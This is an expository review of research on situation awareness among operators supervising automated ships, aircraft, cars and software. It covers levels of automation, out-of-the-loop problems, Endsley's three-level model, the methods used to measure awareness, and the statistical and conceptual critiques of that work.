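# Loss of situation awareness in operators of autonomous systems and in coordinated human-machine teams

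## Supervising a machine that acts on its own

Situation awareness means perceiving the elements of a situation that matter, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. A driver has it when she knows that a cyclist on her right is coming up behind a parked van and will probably swing out. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have worried for decades about what happens to a person's situation awareness when a machine takes over the task.

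Pilots who fly by hand learn the aircraft's height and speed in the course of flying it, but pilots who watch an autopilot have to make an effort to keep track of them, and may suddenly need to know them if the autopilot fails. Drivers of automated cars, control-room staff and people who oversee software agents have similar difficulties. The problem gets worse when several people each supervise their own machines and have to coordinate their work.

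### From manual to supervisory control

In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Sheridan (1984) drew manual control as two boxes, a human operator and the process under control. Feedback ran from the process to the operator, and control actions ran from the operator to the process. Inside the operator's box he put a mental model, the person's lasting understanding of how the system works. He then placed a computer between the boxes, which changed the diagram to supervisory control, where a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes when necessary.

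The computer splits the work into two loops. The inner loop runs between the computer and the process, with no person in it, and the outer loop runs between the person and the computer. On an uncrewed cargo ship, for example, the computer repeatedly checks the heading and corrects the steering, as a helmsman would on an ordinary ship. An operator ashore enters the route, monitors the voyage and changes the route if she dislikes what she sees.

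Sheridan listed what the person in the outer loop has to do: plan, teach the computer by giving it commands, monitor what it does, notice when it has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from experience. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* gives nearly the same list, but with diagnosing problems as a separate task. Sheridan admits there that even with this list, it is hard to say what the person's proper role is in any particular setting. Only intervening looks much like the old manual job, and it may also be the rarest task on the list.

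Two features of Sheridan's diagrams matter for awareness. First, the operator's feedback now reaches her through the computer, so she checks the machine largely from its own reports. Second, Sheridan often divided the computer into one part near the person and one or more parts near the task, joined by a link that may be slow or low-bandwidth. The ship's operator cannot feel the hull roll and receives only the data the designers chose to send ashore, after a short delay. The same arrangement lets one station coordinate many machines, which is a large part of its commercial appeal.

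### How much the machine does

A task can be automated to different degrees and at different stages. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, a machine at the first stage would draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, one at the second would combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, one at the third would recommend a treatment, and one at the fourth, such as an automatic infusion pump, would deliver it.

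Within each stage the machine's share can run from nothing to everything. These shares are largely independent of one another, so that a doctor can receive a fully automatic diagnosis and then choose the treatment unaided. For the cargo ship, low and high levels at each stage might look like this:

| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar shows every echo and the operator picks out the ones to watch | The system tracks all vessels and displays only those it ranks as relevant |
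| Analysing it | The system computes how close another vessel will pass, on request | The system classifies every vessel by risk of collision |
| Choosing an action | The system lists possible changes of course | The system selects one |
| Carrying it out | The system holds a rudder angle that the operator has set | The system steers the whole manoeuvre |

Parasuraman and colleagues also set out ten levels for the choosing stage, which Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) reprints in full. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always informs the person at level 7, does so on request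 at level 8, and does so at level 9 only when its own rules require it. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when an operator doesn't respond, for example because they are looking at another screen. The machine waits at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

The degree of automation combines the stage a machine reaches with its level, meaning how independently it works at that stage. Degrees can only be ranked. Other things being equal, a system is more automated if it works at a higher level, reaches a later stage, or both. Two systems can't be ranked if one reaches a later stage but the other works at a higher level in an earlier stage. For example, one ship's computer might classify every collision risk without help but leave the choice of course to the operator, while another classifies risks only roughly and then proposes a course. Ranking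 them would require a common scale for levels of analysis and levels of choice, and it is doubtful that anyone can build one.

People who work with the machines often use coarser divisions. Gawron reports that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels: flying by hand, flying on autopilot with guidance that the crew sets for short periods, and flying on autopilot with the flight management computer engaged for hours. She also describes a 1987 proposal by the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener to consider separately how much the computer controls and how much it monitors. A computer can monitor without controlling, as when a lane-departure warning system monitors a driver who does the steering. In supervisory control, the computer usually controls and the person monitors. The stages and levels above do not by themselves show which arrangement a system has.

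### "Automation" and "autonomy"

Neither "automation" nor "autonomy" has a settled definition. Gawron traces definitions of automation back to 1956 and adopts one from 1991 that she describes as widely accepted, which defines it as a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. Autonomy is even less settled, and Goodrich et al. found many definitions of it over thirty years. They describe a common contrast between the two terms, in which automation means roughly a fixed pattern of action that a machine carries out whether or not it achieves the desired effect.

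The glossary of *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines autonomous systems as those that can respond to situations their designers neither programmed for nor anticipated. It allows that a system may be only partly autonomous. Research on human-robot interaction, however, usually defines autonomy as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention, according to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*.

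The same machine can rank high in autonomy under one of these definitions and low under the other. A thermostat runs for years without supervision, so it is highly autonomous by the robotics definition, but it has no autonomy by the National Academies' standard. A planning program that copes well with novel situations but waits for approval at every step ranks high by the National Academies' standard and low by the robotics definition. The National Academies' definition, which is based on capability, matters to the person in charge because she could in principle learn in advance everything a fixed routine will do, but she can't do that with a system that composes its response on the spot. The robotics definition is closer to her daily problem, though, since it describes how long the machine runs without her. Much of the research on operators uses "automation" for both.

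### In, on and out of the loop

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing and acting. A helmsman, for example, sees that the ship has drifted off its heading, turns the wheel, checks the new heading and corrects again. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" in a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace patent application, which described a computer directing aircraft while the controller stood aside. The phrase then spread without an agreed definition. In the literature, some writers used it to mean that the driver had taken her hands off the wheel, and others that she had stopped paying attention. Merat and colleagues, a working group from universities, car makers, a US regulator and elsewhere, found that they also disagreed about what the loop was.

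In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) summarise a definition that uses both physical control and monitoring. A driver is in the loop when she physically controls the car and monitors the driving, on the loop when she only monitors, and out of the loop when she does not monitor. So a driver who steers while reading a message is out of the loop. The ship's operator ashore, who does not steer in normal running, is on the loop at best.

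Merat and colleagues describe driving as a set of nested loops, a distinction that matters for supervisors of every kind. The innermost loop covers steering and braking from moment to moment, the next covers manoeuvres such as changing lanes over seconds to minutes, and the outermost covers navigation over minutes to hours. A machine can run the inner loops while a person handles the outermost. The person is then outside the innermost loop by design, which is harmless as long as the machine works properly. The problem arises when the person no longer follows the process closely enough to take over well, whether from boredom, misplaced trust or a display that leaves too much out. In research on operators, "out of the loop" usually refers to this state.

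Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" hides what the person actually does in AI systems that make or recommend decisions, for example in health care or finance. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors, instructions go out to motors and rudders, and the sensors pick up the result. Keeping a friend "in the loop" just means giving them information, usually without expecting them to act. They say deployed decision systems gather data from many places and send the decision somewhere else, so there is no loop for a person to be in. The phrase still suggests control, and a supplier can use it much as a polluter uses a green label. On their reading, EU data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation only where a decision rests solely on automated processing, so adding a nominal human reviewer may be enough to remove that right.

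This argument is about language and has no new measurements behind it, though Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and fieldwork to supply them. They also exempt the machines Sheridan had in mind, granting that a person supervising a remote robot is part of a real loop. A ship's operator, for example, can change the rudder and see the ship turn. But part of their objection still applies to her. "On the loop" means that she watches and could intervene. It leaves open whether she sees the right things, whether she would understand them in time, and whether her intervention would make any difference. Wilson and colleagues want people to ask these questions instead of using the slogan.

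In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate, including emergencies. Automation therefore leaves the operator to handle the hardest cases with skills that have faded from disuse and little knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to rescue an automatic plant in a hurry has no time to do this. She drew on other people's studies, mostly of process plants, and ran no experiment for the paper. Strauch, a former member of staff at the US National Transportation Safety Board, wrote a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*. He counted 1,800 works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by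 November 2016 and judged from later accidents that the problems remained unsolved.

### Two kinds of boundary, and a port

The kind of emergency Bainbridge described often begins when a machine meets conditions it was not designed for. Engineers may call this crossing an "operational boundary". Managers can use the same phrase differently, to mean the point where one crew's job ends and the next crew's begins.

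A machine's operating limits are the conditions under which its makers designed it to work or an authority approved its use. For automated cars, these limits are called the operational design domain, which might cover motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. When conditions go beyond the limits, the operator may have to take control from the machine, which is called a takeover. A team boundary is the point, in place, time, function or organisation, where one team's responsibility ends and another's begins. A shift change, for example, is a boundary in time. The transfer of responsibility between people at a team boundary is called a handover, and it may happen while the machines are working perfectly.

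In an invented example, a remote operator in a control room in another city supervises several uncrewed cargo ships, each of which keeps to its route and avoids traffic by itself. A harbour operator supervises a group of automated tugs that meet an arriving ship and bring it to its berth. Each operator and the machines they supervise form a human-machine team, which means people and autonomous machines working on a common task. The remote operator is responsible for an arriving ship until it crosses a line on the chart a few miles outside the harbour entrance. The harbour operator is then responsible for the ship as well as the tugs, but the ship's computer keeps steering by the remote operator's route and settings until somebody changes them.

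Suppose the ship's navigation system is approved only for visibility of more than a mile. If fog comes down while the ship is still far out, the ship is outside its operating limits and the remote operator has to take control, but responsibility stays with her. In clear weather, responsibility passes to the harbour operator when the ship crosses the line, and nobody has to take over because every machine is well within its limits. If there is fog at the line, the remote operator may be taking control from the ship in the same few minutes in which she hands responsibility to the harbour operator. The tugs have limits too, perhaps a maximum wind speed, so a ship may arrive in weather that is within its own limits but outside theirs.

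## Situation awareness and its three levels

Most researchers use the definition that Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, published in 1988 and built a theory around in 1995. The National Academies reprint it with its three levels marked. Level 1 is the perception of the elements present "within a volume of time and space", level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". The "volume of time and space" limits what the operator has to track. For someone bringing a ship into harbour, it might be the water within ten miles and the next hour or two.

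Researchers took a while to settle on this wording. Lloyd Hitchcock, a consultant on air traffic control, collected rival definitions for a 1993 conference, including one of situation awareness as a skill and another of it as a sixth sense. Gilson, Garland and Koonce remark in the conference proceedings, *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, that the term seemed to mean something different to almost everyone. Endsley's version has since become the usual starting point. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the general definition and counts 2,860 empirical studies in eleven fields, including 600 in driving, 572 in healthcare and 428 in aviation, where the idea began.

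### The levels on the approach to a harbour

Suppose one of the remote operator's cargo ships is six nautical miles from the line where the harbour operator becomes responsible for it. It is travelling at 12 knots, so it will reach the line in half an hour. As before, its navigation system may be used only when visibility is more than a mile. Visibility has fallen from four miles to three in the last ten minutes.

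At level 1, the operator has read the ship's speed, its distance from the line and the visibility, and she remembers the earlier visibility. At level 2, she understands that fog is coming in and that the ship's margin is shrinking. At level 3, she works out that if visibility keeps falling by a mile every ten minutes, it will reach the limit in twenty minutes, when the ship will still be ten minutes short of the line, so she will have to take control before she hands the ship over.

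She can make an error at any of these levels. If the visibility reading is on a screen she hasn't looked at for 15 minutes, she makes a level 1 error. If she reads it correctly but thinks the limit for this ship is half a mile, she makes a level 2 error. If she knows the limit and sees the fog thickening, but assumes visibility will stay above the limit until the ship reaches the line, she makes a level 3 error. All three errors could leave her equally unprepared, but they need different remedies. For example, a more prominent display might prevent the level 1 error but not the level 3 error.

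The levels build on one another, since an operator can't understand a reading she hasn't seen, but they don't run in a fixed order. For example, an operator who expects fog will check the visibility more often, so her projection affects what she perceives. Endsley stressed this in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), in response to critics who had read her levels as a rigid sequence.

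### Goals, attention, working memory and mental models

In Endsley's theory, an operator's goals determine which facts matter to her. A ship's operator watches speed and distance when she is trying to keep to the timetable, and the fog when she is trying to keep the ship within its operating limits. An alarm or a surprising reading can also make her change goals. If she stays fixed on the timetable, she may miss a worrying reading even when it is on her screen.

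Attention limits how much she can take in. While she deals with an engine alarm on one ship, she isn't reading the visibility at another. Working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about, limits how much she can combine. To notice that the fog is thickening, she has to compare the new visibility figure with the old one, which a phone call may make her forget. A graph of visibility over the past hour would spare her from having to remember it.

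Mental models let experienced people work around many of these limits. An operator who has worked this coast for years may recognise a fog bank from two readings and the time of day, and know roughly how fast it will move, while a novice would have to work through the figures one by one. But the model may not fit the case. If most of the ships she supervises can sail in half a mile of visibility, three miles will look comfortable to her, even for a ship that needs more.

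The National Academies distinguish a person's mental models from her situation model, the picture of current events that she keeps updating with the help of those mental models. Situation awareness is this current picture. Endsley calls the process of forming it situation assessment, and some of the early disagreement over definitions arose because writers used one term for both the picture and the process.

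### What situation awareness is not

Attention is a means to awareness, but a person can look straight at a reading and fail to take it in. Workload is the effort a task demands. An operator may lose track of a ship because he is overworked or because he is bored with too little to do. Trust is an attitude towards the machine. An operator who trusts the ship's computer too much may stop checking it and become less aware, but another may trust it just as much because she has checked it carefully and knows what it is doing.

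Awareness also differs from the quality of a decision. The operator who knows that fog will reach the ship before the ship reaches the line still has to choose whether to slow down, take control early or ask the harbour operator to accept the ship sooner, and she may choose badly. Performance also depends on factors such as skill, equipment and luck.

Operators can have good situation awareness and still have a bad outcome, as United Airlines flight 232 shows. In 1989 one of the aircraft's engines broke up and disabled the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. The crew worked out what they had lost, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke apart on landing and more than a hundred people died, though most of those on board survived. Gilson and colleagues cite the landing as a success that shows the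 value of studying situation awareness.

An operator with poor awareness can also get a good result. Our ship operator might not notice the fog or realize that the ship is about to go outside its limits. If the fog then lifts, the ship still berths on time and her record for the day is spotless. Endsley therefore treats the link between awareness and performance as probabilistic, meaning that good awareness improves the odds of a good result but doesn't guarantee it.

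### Where pilots' awareness fails

In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley tried to find out which level causes the most trouble. They identified situation awareness errors in incident reports that aviation staff had voluntarily sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, then sorted the errors by level. About 76% were at level 1, 20% at level 2 and between 3% and 4% at level 3.

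Their level 1 errors included cases where the information was missing, hard to detect, misread, or noticed and then forgotten. The most common cause, behind roughly a third of all the errors, was that the crew did not look at available information. Level 2 errors arose because someone lacked a suitable mental model or applied the wrong one. A typical level 3 error was to assume that a current trend would continue.

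The figures do not show that perception is harder than projection, because they divide up the errors without measuring how often pilots succeeded at each level. Failures at level 1 also hide whatever would have gone wrong later, since a pilot who never saw the altimeter had no opportunity to misunderstand it. The reports were voluntary, so they are not a representative sample of flights, and it is easier to report "I didn't see the altitude" than to reconstruct a poor forecast. The figures do suggest that many incidents begin when someone fails to look at something in plain view, a problem that adding more displays may not solve.

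### Three ways to measure it

Researchers usually ask people questions, and the main methods differ in when they ask and what they count as a good answer. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, they freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator about the situation. They then compare her answers with the true state of the simulation. A freeze in the middle of the fog example might go like this:

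| Question | Level | True answer | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the visibility at the ship? | 1 | 3 miles | 3 miles | 1 |
| How far is the ship from the line? | 1 | 6 miles | 6 miles | 1 |
| What kind of vessel is nearest to it? | 1 | Ferry | Fishing boat | 0 |
| Which of your ships has the least margin? | 2 | This one | This one | 1 |
| Is the wind too strong for the tugs? | 2 | Yes | No | 0 |
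| Will the ship reach the line before visibility drops to its limit? | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |

She answers two of the three level 1 questions correctly and one of the two at level 2, but misses the only one at level 3. Her total of three out of six wouldn't show the most serious problem, which is that she doesn't expect to have to take control. A real experiment would repeat the freeze several times with different questions and many operators.

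Researchers using the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leave the simulation running and the screens on. A researcher, perhaps playing a colleague on the telephone, asks whether the operator is ready for a question and asks it once she accepts. Suppose she accepts after five seconds, looks up the visibility and correctly answers the last question in the table twelve seconds later. A second operator gives the same answer in three seconds. Researchers rate the second operator's awareness higher, on the grounds that she either already knew the answer or knew exactly where to find it. They treat the delay before accepting the question as a sign of workload.

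The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks the operator to rate herself afterwards. In its short form she gives marks from 1 to 7 for how well she understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of her attention (D) and how much attention she had available to supply (S). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

If she rates her understanding 6, demand 3 and supply 5, her score is 6 − (3 − 5) = 8 on a scale from −5 to 13. So the same operator rates her own awareness as moderately good, answers correctly but slowly under SPAM, and misses half the questions under SAGAT.

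SART can't detect what the operator doesn't know she missed. Its formula also includes workload, so if she had rated the demand at 6 instead of 3, her score would have dropped from 8 to 5 with no change in her understanding. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which compares fourteen earlier reviews, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and methods that question people about the facts. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness higher.

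SPAM lets an operator look up the answer, which makes it hard to separate what she knew from what she could find. She can also put off a question until she has a quiet moment, so the method may miss the busy periods when awareness is most likely to suffer. SAGAT blanks the screens, so an operator who sensibly relies on her display for the ferry's position gets no credit for knowing where to look. It also needs a simulator, and the researchers have to decide in advance what a competent operator ought to know. Eye trackers avoid questions but mainly show where a person looked.

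Researchers still dispute whether the questions themselves disturb the work. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley found harm to performance or workload in six of fifteen studies that used SPAM and in none of the eleven that examined the effect of SAGAT. Other reviewers still regard freezes as intrusive, partly because a freeze could alter awareness itself or interrupt safety-critical work in real life. The meta-review recommends SAGAT as the best method available, but it found limited evidence for most of the 38 tools it identified. There is little evidence of reliability even for SAGAT. In one study of nursing students, a common index of whether the questions measure the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7.

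### Does awareness predict performance?

The case for SAGAT and SPAM rests largely on *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021). Endsley examined sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference between conditions that theory predicted, such as between a better and a worse display. SAGAT did so in about 86% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as she intended. SPAM did so in 64%. A high share is encouraging, but it assumes that the predicted difference existed. Endsley also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which counts against the suspicion that SAGAT's freezes simply test memory.

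Her second finding was that awareness predicts performance. The correlation averaged 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These values are fairly large for psychology. The National Academies cite the 47 studies she drew this from as evidence that awareness is critical to effective performance.

The method behind these figures was unusual. Most of the studies reported several correlations because they used several measures of awareness or performance. Endsley gave a study full marks if at least one correlation was positive and statistically significant, half marks if the best was only marginal, and zero otherwise. She left correlations that failed this test out of her averages. She reasoned that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, so a study might easily compare things that there was no reason to expect to be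 related.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that Endsley had used the results to decide which comparisons were relevant. (Endsley's paper appeared online in 2019, before its 2021 publication.) The typical paper in their set had 24 participants and three correlations. In a study of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on a one-tailed test, so an average of only the significant results must be fairly large whatever the true correlation is.

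The scoring was generous too. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29. A single test with 24 participants then has a 41% chance of being significant, but if we treat three tests as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, a paper with three independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one significant result.

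Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 correlations reported in detail. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 222 of the correlations were smaller than Endsley's average. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so the correction cuts that share from about 21% to about 8%. The lower figure also has problems, because ten of the papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. Bakdash and colleagues kept those papers so that their average would be comparable with Endsley's, but say the papers would probably not qualify for a proper systematic review.

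Later syntheses point to a similar result. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found average effects of about medium size for the ten measures they examined. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) covers 87 studies and finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance.

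I would expect a moderate correlation if Endsley's probabilistic account is right, because skill, equipment and luck also affect performance, and unreliable measures make any correlation look weaker than it is.

But a correlation can't show that awareness causes good performance, because able, well-rested operators may do better both at answering questions and at steering ships. Studies that change what operators know, for example by giving half of them a better display, are a better test of causation, provided the display doesn't also make the task easier in some other way.

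### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

People have made large claims about the concept's role in accidents from early on. SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, says in its slides that situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of the airline accidents between 1989 and 1992 that involved human error. Gilson and colleagues report a view expressed at the 1993 conference that loss of situation awareness had led to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401. The flight's crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light in 1972 and did not notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades.

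Critics reply that such statements explain nothing. John Flach made the point in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel widened it in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), and Dekker pressed it again in *The Danger of Losing Situation Awareness* (2015). Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Investigators infer that an operator had lost situation awareness from the fact that she acted wrongly.
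2. They then give the loss of awareness as the cause of the wrong action.
3. They judge what she should have known by what they know themselves, after the accident has shown which details mattered.
4. The term puts one broad label in place of another, without breaking the event down into mechanisms that anyone could test.
5. So "loss of situation awareness" redescribes the accident in hindsight, and tends to blame the operator for it.

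The circle formed by the first two premises comes from Flach. Most of the fourth premise comes from Dekker and Hollnagel, who use complacency as their main example of a label mistaken for an explanation. Dekker's later paper focuses on hindsight and blame.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the charge of circularity in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that awareness concerns the state of the world, so researchers can check it against the facts, separately from what the operator decides or how well she performs. SAGAT checks awareness this way. The ship operator in the table got the fog question wrong before anything had happened to the ship, and her answer would still have been wrong if the fog had later lifted. In experiments, then, the first premise is false and there is no circularity.

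The objection often holds for accidents. Nobody measured the awareness of Eastern 401's crew during the flight. But investigators sometimes have evidence of what people believed that doesn't depend on the crash. Seconds before impact, the cockpit voice recorder picked up the first officer asking whether they were still at 2,000 feet. His question is far better evidence than the wreckage that he had the altitude wrong. Where no such evidence exists, the first two premises stand, and they cast doubt on figures like the 88%. The 1996 classification of pilots' errors is also open to the objection because it relied on accounts written after things had gone wrong, although the people who wrote them could describe what they had been thinking.

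Laboratory studies also rely on a weaker form of the third premise. Researchers who write their questions beforehand avoid hindsight, but they still decide which facts count. Hitchcock raised this problem in 1993, when he questioned the practice of scoring an operator's picture of the world against the experimenter's. He pointed out that even altitude is ambiguous, because it can mean height above the ground or above sea level. An operator may also have a good reason to ignore something on the researchers' list. Studying the job carefully beforehand reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

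Hitchcock also objected to the word "loss". He doubted that the people in such accidents ever had no idea of the world around them, and thought that a faulty picture caused far more trouble than having none. An investigator who says that the crew lost awareness can stop there, without asking why they believed, for example, that they were at 2,000 feet.

The critics are partly right about the fourth premise. The phrase "loss of situation awareness" doesn't identify a mechanism by itself, but the three levels divide the problem into parts that lead to different predictions and remedies. It is less clear whether the theory can be refuted. If any correlation above zero is compatible with a probabilistic link, hardly any result could count against it, and Endsley's practice of averaging only the significant correlations made a negative finding even harder to reach. But when Bakdash and colleagues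 counted all the results, the estimated correlation dropped by more than a third. So the strength of the link can be tested, and the stronger claims about it have held up poorly.

The conclusion about blame doesn't follow from the premises alone. In *Situation Awareness: Operationally Necessary and Scientifically Grounded* (2015), Endsley replied to Dekker that finding a gap in awareness should lead investigators to look for its causes in displays, training and the organisation of work. Some of the critics would go further and treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues describe this as one of the families of models in *State-of-science*. Dekker worries that, in practice, investigators or judges will treat "loss of situation awareness" as a finding of fault and look no further. Experiments with operators can't settle whether that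 happens, because it depends on how investigators and judges use the phrase.

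## How automation takes the operator out of the loop

Critics say that "loss of situation awareness" names no mechanism, but research on automation offers several. They fit into an argument with three steps:

1. Automation changes what the operator does, mostly from acting to watching.
2. This change lowers her situation awareness.
3. When the automation fails, her low awareness makes her response late or wrong.

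Step 1 is close to a definition of supervisory control, but steps 2 and 3 need evidence. Step 2 would be false if operators watched a machine as closely as they used to steer it. Step 3 would be false if a loud alarm and a simple drill were enough for operators to correct the problem, regardless of what they knew beforehand.

"Watching" also covers several jobs. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) distinguish three: supervisor, monitor and passive information processor. A supervisor can still choose a plan for dealing with a fault, give the system a new goal or take back some of the work. A monitor waits for a sign of trouble, such as a gauge passing a certain temperature. A passive information processor keeps track of the decisions a computer or colleague makes, and accepts or rejects them. The remote operator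 of our cargo ships probably does all three in a single shift. Kaber and Endsley think people are badly suited to each role, for overlapping reasons.

### Failing vigilance and missing feedback

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when very little happens. It tends to decline over time, so after an hour an operator may miss a warning light that she would have spotted in the first five minutes. Missing the light is a level 1 failure of situation awareness. People who spend forty minutes watching for hazards in a simulated automated car report stress and a high workload, and they get worse at spotting the hazards as the drive goes on.

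Professionals can also lose vigilance when they supervise automation. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, asked 14 Italian air traffic controllers to oversee simulated traffic around an airport. Software planned the arrivals and sent most of the commands, and the controllers had to intervene only in conflicts or emergencies, which the researchers deliberately kept rare. Brain recordings showed that vigilance fell during the long automated scenario, as did eye tracking, performance measures and the controllers' own ratings. In another scenario, the software returned some tasks to the controllers whenever the recordings suggested that their vigilance was falling, and they stayed more involved.

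The second scenario suggests that the controllers lost vigilance partly because of the automation, and not just because they were tired. But they never worked a whole scenario by hand, so the experiment can't show how much vigilance they would have lost without automation. The recordings also measured the controllers' alertness, not what they knew about the traffic.

Feedback is a different problem, because the information may never reach the operator at all. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew knew about the engine. But the autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left, and a pilot flying by hand would have felt that growing effort in his arms. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered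 it. (Kaber and Endsley use the same near-disaster as an example, but give the wrong airline and date it to 1989.)

In this case, the autopilot worked so smoothly that it hid the signs of trouble. The crew missed a cue at level 1 (perception), which also weakened their understanding of how close the aircraft was to going out of control. More vigilance would have helped only if they had known to look at the angle of the wheel. Designers have to decide which of these cues to replace for the operator ashore.

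### Complacency

An operator may also stop checking a machine because she has seen no reason to check it. Researchers call this complacency. Unlike an operator whose vigilance is failing, a complacent one may be wide awake and busy with something else. Complacency also affects level 1 first, because the operator looks too seldom or not at all.

In the classic study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people in all. Each person completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered to keep on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions and corrected those it found. Participants were supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed and step in.

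For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants with the constant routine had become much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. They detected about 33% of them, while participants whose routine kept changing detected about 82%.

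In the second experiment, participants only monitored the gauges, and they detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation for the problem, because monitoring alone should be more boring than monitoring alongside other tasks. The problem appeared when other tasks competed for attention, which suggests that participants had decided, perhaps without noticing, that the gauges did not need watching.

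If a routine catches seven malfunctions in eight and the steering needs constant correction, it is sensible to spend most of your attention on the steering, so the participants weren't obviously wrong to do that. To show that they were complacent in the ordinary, disapproving sense, you would have to work out how often a well-informed person should have checked the gauges and then find that the participants checked less often, which a count of missed failures can't establish.

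Kaber and Endsley use "complacency" for an attitude, excessive trust in the computer, while Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, use it for a behaviour, the difficulty operators have in monitoring automated systems. If complacency is poor monitoring, it can't also explain poor monitoring, which is the circularity Dekker and Hollnagel complained about. Researchers can avoid it by measuring trust, or how often people look at the gauges, separately from how many failures they miss.

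The 33% and 82% come from comparing a routine that behaved consistently with one that didn't. Some of the people in the constant condition had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people stop checking a machine because it is consistent than that they do so because it performs well.

### Passive processing, and the experiment of Endsley and Kiris

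An operator who is alert, checks her screens and has all the information she needs can still understand less than if she were doing the work herself. To choose a route by hand, she has to compare the alternatives, and in doing so she learns why one is better. If the computer chooses, she can read the same facts and agree without making the comparison. Similarly, psychologists have found that people usually remember a word better if they had to come up with it than if they only read it. Passive processing would mainly damage level 2, but also level 3, because without that understanding she has nothing to base a projection on.

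Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the whole argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. An expert system, a program that applies rules meant to capture a specialist's knowledge, helped them to a greater or lesser extent:

| Level of control | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Manual | The participant, without help |
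| Decision support | The participant, after seeing the system's recommendations |
| Consensual | The system, if the participant agrees |
| Monitored | The system, unless the participant objects |
| Full automation | The system, and the participant can't intervene |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris timed those decisions and asked participants questions about the situation to measure their awareness at different levels.

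Participants who had worked with automation did about as well on the level 1 questions as those who had worked by hand, but worse on the level 2 questions. They knew the facts about the journey but had not worked out what those facts meant for the choice of route. They also took longer to decide after the failure. The losses were greatest under full automation, and keeping the participant involved in the decision reduced them.

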